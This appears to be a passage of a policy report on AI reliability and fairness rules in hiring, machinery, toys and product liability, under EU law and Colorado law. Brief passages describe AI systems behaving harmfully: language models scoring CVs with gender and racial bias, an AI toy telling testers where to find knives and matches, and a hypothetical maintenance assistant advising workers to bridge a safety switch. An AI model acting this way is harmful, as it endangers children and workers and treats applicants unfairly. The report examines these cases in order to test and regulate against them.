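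In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 randomised CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience and education, and gave Black men lower scores than otherwise similar white men. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of selection by about one to three percentage points.

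An older study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found a preference for men. It ranked CVs with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. White-associated names came out ahead in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in 11.1%. These percentages count how often one group had a significant advantage, whatever its size, so they aren't directly comparable with Rozado's 56.9%, which also came from a different type of model. A product that searches CVs with an embedding model and then ranks the best matches with a chatbot could have both biases, one at each stage.

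The two 2025 results would fare differently under the four-fifths rule. In Rozado's test, the men's rate divided by the women's is 43.1 ÷ 56.9, or 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the models in the larger study passed 50% of one group and 48% of another, the ratio would be 0.96. Yet the underlying preference could be equally slight in both cases, because when a model must choose between two equally good CVs, a tiny preference can determine the result every time. Real applicants differ in ways that usually matter more than a name. Rozado's figure is a good reason not to ask a model to pick between two close candidates, but it doesn't reliably estimate what would happen to a thousand real applicants.

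These audits all change names and keep qualifications fixed, so they would miss a tool that marks applicants down for career gaps, as other counterfactual tests would. They also use the researchers' prompts, which matters because Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that adding realistic company details to a hiring prompt could bring back biases that simple instructions had removed. The CV vendor can copy the method at little cost, using its own prompt and its customers' job descriptions. It should score each CV separately, or in both orders if it has to compare them. It should also report results for Black men and other combined groups, since averages by sex or race alone could have hidden the lower scores that the five models gave to Black men.

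## Machinery and product law on failures and defects

Robustness has a narrower and much stricter meaning in machine building than in lending or hiring. Engineers start from a *safety function*, a part of the machine whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, and estimate how often it could fail dangerously. On the press in the running example, one safety function stops the tool when a hand comes near it. Only dangerous failures count towards the rate, such as letting the press close on a hand. A needless stop, which loses the factory a few seconds, does not count. A press that often stops needlessly can therefore still earn the highest safety rating, whereas a medical app that raised false alarms all day would do badly under the FDA's proposals. Needless stops still create an indirect risk, because workers who are tired of them tend to find ways to disable the guard.

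### Dangerous failures per hour

The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions into five performance levels:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
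| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The builder chooses the level by considering how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. A press that a worker loads by hand usually needs level e, because the injury would be severe, the worker reaches in hundreds of times a day, and the worker couldn't pull a hand back in time.

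Suppose a tester wants to show, just by running machines, that a safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, which is the upper limit for level d. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when the true rate is one in a million hours:

e^(−T ÷ 1,000,000) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 million hours

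The test requires about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, equal to about 342 machines running day and night for a year. If the tester sees one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Showing that the function meets the limit for level e takes 30 million hours.

Builders calculate the rate from the press's parts rather than testing presses this way. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the inputs: how many redundant channels the function has, how long each channel runs on average before a dangerous failure, what fraction of such failures the machine detects by itself, and how well the channels resist failing together from a common cause. A single channel with an average of 100 years between dangerous failures has a rate of 1 ÷ 876,000 hours, or 1.14 per million hours, which is level c. A second channel and regular self-checks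 can lower the rate enough to reach level d or e. For more complicated designs, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026) provides formulas based on Markov models, which track the probability of each combination of working and failed parts.

The calculation works because engineers have decades of data on how relays and valves wear out. A language model makes mistakes in response to particular inputs, not through wear, so its hourly rate of mistakes depends on how often the factory produces those inputs. Two copies of the model provide poor redundancy because both are likely to misread the same instruction. Test hours from one factory may also be weak evidence of how the model will perform in another, and updating the model weakens the evidence from hours already collected.

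ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It describes methods and risks but doesn't certify anything. A three-part technical specification is meant to go further. Its first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, will contain the requirements. The third part, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

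### What a robot's success rate leaves out

Developers of general models for robots report a different measure, the success rate. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. It reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

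The robot's 96% success rate cannot be compared with the limits in the table, because it measures whether the robot completed the task, not whether it hurt anyone. At a hypothetical 60 parts an hour, a 4% failure rate would mean 2.4 failures an hour, more than two million times the limit for level d. But most of those failures are probably parts that the robot dropped or put in the wrong slot, which hurt nobody. Some attempts counted as successes could also be harmful, since a robot that knocks a worker over on its way to the box and then packs the part correctly has still completed the task.

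To convert one number to the other, a tester would need to know how often the robot endangers someone during any task, successful or not, and how many tasks it does in an hour. A better success rate wouldn't provide either figure. Even 100 successes in 100 episodes would show, at 95% confidence, only that the model fails in less than about 3% of such episodes.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes some measures that come closer, including the rate of unsafe actions and whether a person can interrupt the system. It suggests them as evidence for a safety analysis and doesn't claim to be a functional safety standard. The unsafe-action rate counts the right events, but a builder would still have to convert it into failures per hour in a real factory.

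### A simpler safety function around the model

Builders usually design the machine so that nobody needs a failure rate for the model. On the press, the builder can install a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening that cuts the drive when something interrupts a beam. If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the press takes 0.15 seconds to stop, the hand travels 30 cm in that time. Whatever the model outputs, the curtain has to be at least 30 cm from the tool, plus an allowance for how far fingers get before a beam detects them.

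It can enter indirectly, though, if the model can change the stopping time. If an operator types "run this batch faster" and the model picks a setting at which the press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, the hand now travels 50 cm in that time and the curtain is too close. The builder has to put a speed limit in a controller that the model can't alter, and place the curtain for the worst case within that limit. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218 calls for checks such as checksums, which reveal whether someone has altered the safety settings.

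UpDoc's fixed dose calculation follows the same principle, which works well wherever engineers can express the danger as a number and define a safe state to fall back on. A humanoid robot has no such state, because cutting its power makes it fall over, possibly onto someone, while an industrial arm can lose power and stay put. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* observes that research on this problem has aimed at keeping the robot upright or softening the fall, which is different from certifying a stop on command. The software that keeps the robot balanced becomes part of the safety function, so it needs the evidence that the designers had hoped to avoid producing.

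Harmful advice is even harder to guard against. Suppose the machine builder also offers a maintenance assistant based on the same model, and it generates advice to bridge a faulty door switch to get the press running. No sensor can detect bad advice, and a technician who follows it disables the guard that was meant to make the model's mistakes harmless.

Other hazards are physical but too varied to specify. A household robot can respect every limit on force and speed while it puts a plastic bowl on a hot hob or leaves tablets within a toddler's reach. Engineers cannot write a rule for every such case, and only the model has the general judgement needed to recognise these hazards. In such products the model is the safety function, whatever the maker calls it, and no method currently exists to show that it meets the limit for level d.

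### The EU Machinery Regulation

The main EU law on the press is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to assess a machine's risks and reduce them in a fixed order: remove the hazard, guard against what remains, then warn users about what the guards don't cover. The assessment must include foreseeable misuse, such as an operator typing an absurd instruction. The US has no equivalent approval or marking scheme for industrial machines in general. Its workplace safety rules mainly require employers to guard the machines.

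Several provisions cover machines that learn. Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Neither a person nor the machine itself may change settings during a learning phase if the change could create a danger. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

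Most presses that workers load by hand are on a list of risky machines. Builders can assess these machines themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as evidence of compliance. But if a builder uses a self-evolving machine-learning system for a safety function, an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine that system. This gives the builder another reason to use a light curtain instead.

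The scope of "self-evolving" is unclear. A model frozen after training doesn't change itself in the factory, so it may fall outside the term, although it can be just as unpredictable as one that does. Trade associations complained that the meaning was unsettled and asked to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the associations had dropped the request by March 2026 without giving a reason. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that guidance on AI was still pending in April, while officials were checking about 670 older standards for gaps. The guide the officials are preparing will not be binding.

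### Why machinery left most of the AI Act

Until July 2026, a machine with AI in a safety function could come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's full set of duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a builder that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards can use them as evidence of compliance with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

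The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for convenience, user assistance, performance or quality control, in ways unrelated to safety, doesn't count. However, another clause still includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the maker's label isn't decisive.

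The model that turns typed instructions into press settings is probably just a convenience if the controller caps the speed and the light curtain is far enough away, because a wrong setting then only ruins some metal. If the model can set a speed at which the press no longer stops in time, its failure would endanger the worker, and it is probably a safety component even if it is marketed as an assistant. Capping the speed and placing the light curtain far enough away makes the press safer and also reduces the builder's paperwork, which is a good feature of the rule.

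#### The argument about cost

Manufacturers wanted the move because they otherwise expected to pay for two assessments of the same machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, puts the first-year saving at up to €600,000 for a typical small or medium-sized firm. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry, cites the Commission's cost estimates of up to €319,000 for each high-risk product, or €23,850 to €40,400 if the firm can reuse its existing management systems. ZVEI thinks the real costs are higher. Machine builders have long had to document their risk assessments, so many should face costs closer to the lower estimate than the headline figures imply.

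The stronger argument for the move is that an inspector who knows presses can better judge whether an AI fault matters on a press than someone who applies one checklist to presses and CV tools. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, wanted machinery moved but said during the negotiations that it would rather keep the original rules than accept a complicated halfway solution.

#### The unions' objections

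Trade unions opposed the change. One federation of industrial unions, industriAll Europe, objects that the strictest safeguards no longer apply to machinery automatically. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that workers now have to wait until 2028 for AI-specific protection, and that standards can't fill the gap because they can't create duties that the law doesn't contain.

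The delay is a weaker objection than it looks, because the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for medical devices and toys to August 2028. Machinery would probably have had to wait even if it had stayed in Section A. The forklift's braking system also remains a safety component under the new definition, since its whole purpose is to prevent injury. Ståhl and Romani worry that lawmakers might narrow the term again.

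The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving systems to keep logs, but only to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for them. A forklift driver or safety representative has no right to see the logs under that rule. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

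The amended AI Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the product maker. The Commission doesn't have to carry that article over into the Machinery Regulation, which could matter to developers of general-purpose models. They still owe some general documentation under the AI Act's separate rules for those models, but a machine builder that wants to know how the model fails on typed machine instructions should have the developer promise that information in the contract.

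### Toys with chatbots

Toys stayed in Section A, and the law firm Cooley lists them among the products whose high-risk duties begin on 2 August 2028. Those duties won't apply to every talking toy, because the AI Act treats a product's AI as high-risk only if the product also needs an independent assessment under its own sector's law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Commission can also limit the AI Act's duties for toys, lifts and medical devices where their own laws already give equivalent protection.

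In a traditional toy test for choking hazards, a tester drops each loose part into a small cylinder about as wide as a young child's throat, and a part that fits inside fails. A teddy bear with a chatbot can pass that test and still explain how to light a match. The US consumer group PIRG reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that an AI bear called Kumma had told the group's testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics. The bear's maker temporarily withdrew it.

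A toymaker can put a filter between the model and the loudspeaker, but the filter also has to interpret language, so it is more complex than a light curtain. For young children, a better option may be to have the model choose only from sentences that people have already checked, although this would make the toy duller. For open conversation, the toymaker can only test samples, which should include long conversations as well as single questions because a child may talk to the toy for hours.

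### Liability for defective software

Machinery and toy laws mostly apply before a sale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, governs who pays after someone is hurt. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will have to keep applying its existing law, interpreted as far as possible in line with the directive, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties.

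The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A braking system that fails once in ten million hours meets the failure-rate limit for level d, but a court may still find it defective if it failed to brake.

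A factory worker would find it very hard to prove a defect inside a language model, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury the worker suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may only need to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury.

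An injured person can claim against the maker of a component as well as the maker of the finished product. Suppose the press's model outputs a force ten times too high, the tool shatters and a fragment blinds the operator. The operator can sue the machine builder, and probably also the model's developer if the model was itself defective, the builder integrated it, and it made the press defective. The developer has a defence if the defect lay in the builder's design or instructions. It could argue that no sensible design lets a language model set the force without a limit. That argument would be stronger if the developer had warned in its documentation that the model sometimes misplaces decimal points. The sales contract can divide the cost between the two companies, but it can't take away the operator's claim.

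The directive covers a narrower range of damage than the AI Act's idea of safety. Covered damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of private property or data. Psychological harm could matter for toys and companion apps. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves, so an applicant whom the CV tool rejects unfairly has no claim under this directive. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a software defect or wrong information.

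### Detecting every worker, and warning them in time

In machine safety, fairness mostly means protecting everyone equally well. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. That provision doesn't mention skin tone, but a camera meant to stop a robot when a person approaches fails if it misses people with dark skin, short people or people in wheelchairs. A light curtain has an advantage because it reacts to a blocked beam whatever the colour of the hand, though its beams must be close enough together to detect the smallest fingers.

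An average miss rate can hide a much higher risk to some workers. A camera might miss 1 in 100,000 approaches by 95% of the workforce and 1 in 1,000 by the other 5%. If everyone approaches equally often, the average is about 6 misses in 100,000, even though the smaller group faces a hundred times the risk of the larger one. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 for each group, a tester needs about 300,000 approaches without a miss from each, and data from the smaller group will be scarce.

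The sensible requirement is a maximum miss rate that the camera has to meet for every group. Equal error rates are also the wrong target for the builder, because it could equalise the groups by making the camera worse for the 95%, which would injure more people without helping anyone.

In machinery and product law, transparency consists of instructions, warnings and signals that people can act on before they get hurt. A worker beside a robot needs to know where the arm will go before it moves, unlike a refused borrower, who needs reasons after the decision. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate what they are going to do and why in a way that operators understand. A language model's description of the next movement could be wrong, so it is safer for the builder to take the movement directly from the controller that will carry it out and show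 it on a screen or project it onto the floor.

The Regulation ranks warnings last, after safe design and guards. The common chatbot notice "AI can make mistakes" would not tell a press operator which mistakes to expect or what to do about them. A useful instruction would say, for example, that the model sometimes confuses millimetres with inches and that the operator must check the displayed stroke length before pressing start. If that confusion could make the press crush a hand, the builder must prevent the movement, even if the warning is clear.

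## Colorado's and the European Union's rules for several sectors at once

Colorado and the European Union have each passed a single AI law that covers several sectors. Such a law might appeal to a company that sells one model to lenders, app makers, CV-screening vendors and machine builders. Each law requires similar paperwork across sectors, but neither sets an acceptable error rate or chooses between measures of fairness, and the older sector rules still apply.

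### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered decisions on loans, jobs, housing, health care, insurance and several other areas. It required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait. The duty applied to companies that used an AI system for such decisions and to the companies that made the system, which Colorado calls developers. The CV vendor is therefore a developer in Colorado, and the company that trained its model may be one too.

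The vendor would have had to tell employers how it tested the tool for discrimination and what it did about possible bias in the data. If it discovered that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and its known customers. An employer using the tool would have needed a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment and a yearly check for discrimination.

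The act didn't specify how to measure discrimination. The impact assessment had to list any metrics the employer used, so one employer could have reported an impact ratio of 0.84 and another only error rates. Because the definition covered only "unlawful" treatment and impact, a court would also have had to consult existing lending or employment law to decide what counted.

### The lawsuit against the 2024 act

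The act never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it to 30 June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it on 9 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI claimed the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The federal government moved to join the suit on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention in a case against state AI rules. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The act exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress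 past discrimination. A legislature could fix that problem by deleting the exemption. The objection to disparate impact itself is much broader, and the department's lawyers made a similar argument about federal employment law in June.

*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI act on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser had said he would not enforce the act that summer, and that an executive order against state AI laws had complicated matters further. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued.

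Federal pressure probably hastened the change but wasn't the only cause. Jenner & Block notes that legislators had been able to agree only on a later start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit was still pending and could delay the new law too. The new law no longer contains the suit's main target, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

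### Notice, records and human review

The Colorado General Assembly's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to a job, a loan or another listed service. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

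| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Documents for deployers | Uses, limitations, training data and tests for discrimination | Uses, known limitations and risks, training data, instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Deployer's own checks | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment and discrimination check | None, but it must keep records for three years |
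| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the decision and the tool's role, correction of data, human review |

The change to the documents may matter most for testing. Under the new law, the CV vendor must disclose known limitations and risks, but it doesn't have to describe any tests for discrimination. The disclosure rule alone gives vendors a reason not to compare pass rates by sex, because they must tell customers about any gap they find but have no known gap to report if they never check.

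The definition of human review is fairly strict. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, such as the CV itself, and must not default to the tool's output. A recruiter who only clicks "confirm" wouldn't qualify. But applicants get this review only if they ask for it after a rejection, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If an employer rejects 5,000 people, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the total is about 42 hours, which a large employer would have trouble calling unreasonable. The weakness is that applicants who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to ask for a review.

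The new law also affects the question raised in *Mobley v. Workday* of whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination. It states that developers and deployers may both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it directs courts to divide the fault between them. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended or agreed to. The law creates no new right to sue, so an applicant must still sue under one of the older laws.

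Suppose a court sets damages at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the employer. The vendor would owe $600,000, and a contract clause making the employer pay the vendor's share would be void. Because of this rule, Holland & Knight (2026) recommends that companies review their AI contracts immediately.

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notices, documents and records. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the company committed it knowingly or repeatedly.

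### When a general-purpose model is covered

The developer of a general-purpose model has duties under the new law only if it designs, markets, documents, configures or contracts for the model to be part of a tool for covered decisions. The developer is exempt if another company builds the model into such a tool without the developer's actual knowledge. The law also does not cover a chatbot that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them.

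If the model's developer signs a contract with the CV vendor that mentions scoring applicants, it will probably have to give the vendor documents about the model and notify it of material updates, including changes to the model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect how it performs in that use. Makers of medical devices would also like a right to such documents and notice. But if the vendor opens an ordinary online account and never explains what it is building, the developer probably has to provide neither, although the applicants face the same risk.

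This gives a developer a reason not to ask what its customers are building. But the opposite rule would be hard to obey, because a developer can't describe its model's limitations in a loan tool it has never heard of. Product makers could solve part of the problem by stating the use in the contract and refusing to buy without the documents.

The Colorado attorney general's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), addresses companies that operate between model developers and customers. In its example, a company builds an application on other firms' language models and sells it to customers. The company must collect the model developers' documents "to the extent possible" and make them available to its customers. If a model's developer is exempt, there may be no such documents to collect.

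The law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A language model that extracts figures from payslips for a loan officer to check might be exempt, while the simple scorecard that turns those figures into a score would be covered. This makes sense if the aim is to control whatever most influences the decision, though it would be odd if the aim were to control opaque technology.

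### Which sectors Colorado exempts

Colorado's 2024 act treated a bank as compliant if its examiners applied rules at least as strict, including regular audits for discrimination. The new law drops this exemption. This change may matter little, because federal guidance on bank models now excludes generative AI and probably wouldn't have met that standard. A lender can still use its federal refusal notice in Colorado if it adds the information the state requires.

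Colorado's new law exempts more of health care than its 2024 act did, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. The 2024 act exempted organisations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, where a health care provider had to act on the AI's recommendation. The new law exempts most of these organisations' activities, but not employment decisions. It also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms.

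Colorado's law therefore covers two of the four products in the running example, the loan tool and the CV tool. It leaves the insulin app to the FDA, and it doesn't cover the press because the press doesn't make the kind of decision the law regulates. A hospital that uses the CV tool to hire nurses must comply, even though much of its clinical software is exempt.

### The attorney general's rules

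Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on 11 August, a revised draft, and a public hearing on 26 October. The revised draft came out on 6 October, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

The statute requires companies to give a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The August draft would also require them to give the principal reasons, including any score that was one of them. In the draft's example, a tenant pays a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100. Under the draft, a company that can't accurately explain why the tool influenced the result would not be complying.

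If the final rules keep these provisions, rejected job applicants in Colorado will have a right to be told why, similar to the right federal law gives refused borrowers. Employers would then have the same problem as lenders, because a language model's explanation may not give the real reasons for its output. They could test the explanations in the same way.

Business groups object to several parts of the revised draft. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a company's model. One applicant's score reveals very little, but thousands of applicants could learn more by comparing scores.

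The revised draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw's best objection is that a trained reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently, so the rule penalises tools for being accurate. But the draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which the company is better placed to produce than the applicant.

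An employer could get the evidence from a simple experiment in which recruiters judge 400 CVs, a random half before seeing the tool's score and the other half after. If they agree with the tool on 80% of the first half and 95% of the second, the score is changing about 15 decisions in every 100. If they agree with it on 80% of both halves, the employer has a good argument that its recruiters decide independently of the score.

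The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has kept the January date but has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from the technology and banking industries, while the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules.

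California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's rules and cover many of the same fields, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where the technology substantially replaces human judgement. A loan tool is outside California's rules if a loan officer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it with the rest of the file and has the authority to disagree. Colorado's rules can still cover that tool, because guiding or assisting the decision may be enough.

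### What the EU requires from model developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developer of a general-purpose model whether or not anyone sells the model for regulated decisions. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give companies that build the model into products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

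Two annexes to the Act set out the minimum contents of these documents. The developer must give product makers information such as the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the maximum input size and the type and origin of the training data. Regulators can also ask for the developer's methods of detecting bias in the data, but these aren't on the product makers' list. A CV vendor would probably find those methods more useful to know than the maximum input size. The vendor can argue that it needs this information to meet its own duties, but the annex doesn't guarantee access to it.

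The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the transparency chapter, a developer should normally answer a product maker's request for necessary information within 14 days. Most large American developers signed the Code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

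#### Why discrimination gets little space in the Code

The safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. The final version lists non-discrimination only among examples of what developers should consider when looking for further systemic risks.

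One argument for this focus is that the Act's definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can score CVs unfairly, but it can't give much help to someone designing a pathogen. Discrimination depends heavily on the vendor's prompt and the employer's cut-off, which the model's developer doesn't control. The Act also addresses discrimination in the duties for high-risk products.

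The EU AI Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks, and a widely used model can repeat one mistake in many places. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 25% of qualified women, and a qualified woman applies to all ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in a million. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is one in four. Real vendors use different prompts, so the true figure would be between these two.

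Leaving the pass mark for a hiring tool to hiring regulators still seems right, because the Code could not sensibly have set one mark for every product. The repeated mistakes are a good reason for developers to at least publish what they know about a model's biases, which the Code barely requires them to do.

The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies applies to the whole company instead of to particular products. It provides for outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls.

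### What the EU requires from high-risk products

Most of the Act's rules on fairness and reliability apply to the maker of a high-risk product. They describe the maker's duties in detail but contain few numbers.

| Duty | What the maker has to do | Number in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data and bias | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and reduce bias | None |
| Information for deployers | State the product's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | None |
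| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an "appropriate" level and withstand errors and faults | None |
| Logs | Record events automatically and keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities | Usually within 15 days |

The Act sets specific time limits for keeping logs and reporting accidents because the same limits can work in every sector. No single accuracy figure would suit both a CV tool and an insulin app, so the maker has to propose an accuracy level and justify it.

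The data duty is hard to apply to products built on a general-purpose model. The Act's drafters largely had in mind makers who train a system on their own data and can check whether that data represents the people the system will affect. A CV vendor that only writes prompts has no access to the model's training data. For systems developed without training a model, the Act applies these data rules only to the test data, but it isn't clear that this covers the vendor, since somebody did train the model inside its tool. The vendor can at least build a test set that represents its customers' applicants and measure the results by group.

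The EU's AI Act lets makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. American lenders have less freedom to collect such data.

Deployers can also have different duties under the same law. A bank must assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it to evaluate a person's creditworthiness, but a private employer usually doesn't have to do this before using the CV tool.

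### The unfinished standards and the new dates

Technical standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into procedures that an auditor can check. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects including data quality, transparency, accuracy and robustness. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. The draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025, and the bodies aimed to deliver the main standards by late 2026.

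Makers who follow a finished standard are presumed to comply with the Act only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standards are unlikely to set one pass mark for every product. A standard on bias can describe how to calculate an impact ratio and what to record, but requiring 0.8 in every product would apply a threshold from American hiring to unrelated products such as insulin apps.

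The July 2026 amendment gives makers more time, but the dates below are fixed, so the duties will begin even if some standards are still missing. In that case the Commission can write common specifications itself.

| Product | Colorado's law from 1 January 2027 | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Loan tool | Covered | From 2 December 2027 |
| CV tool | Covered | From 2 December 2027 |
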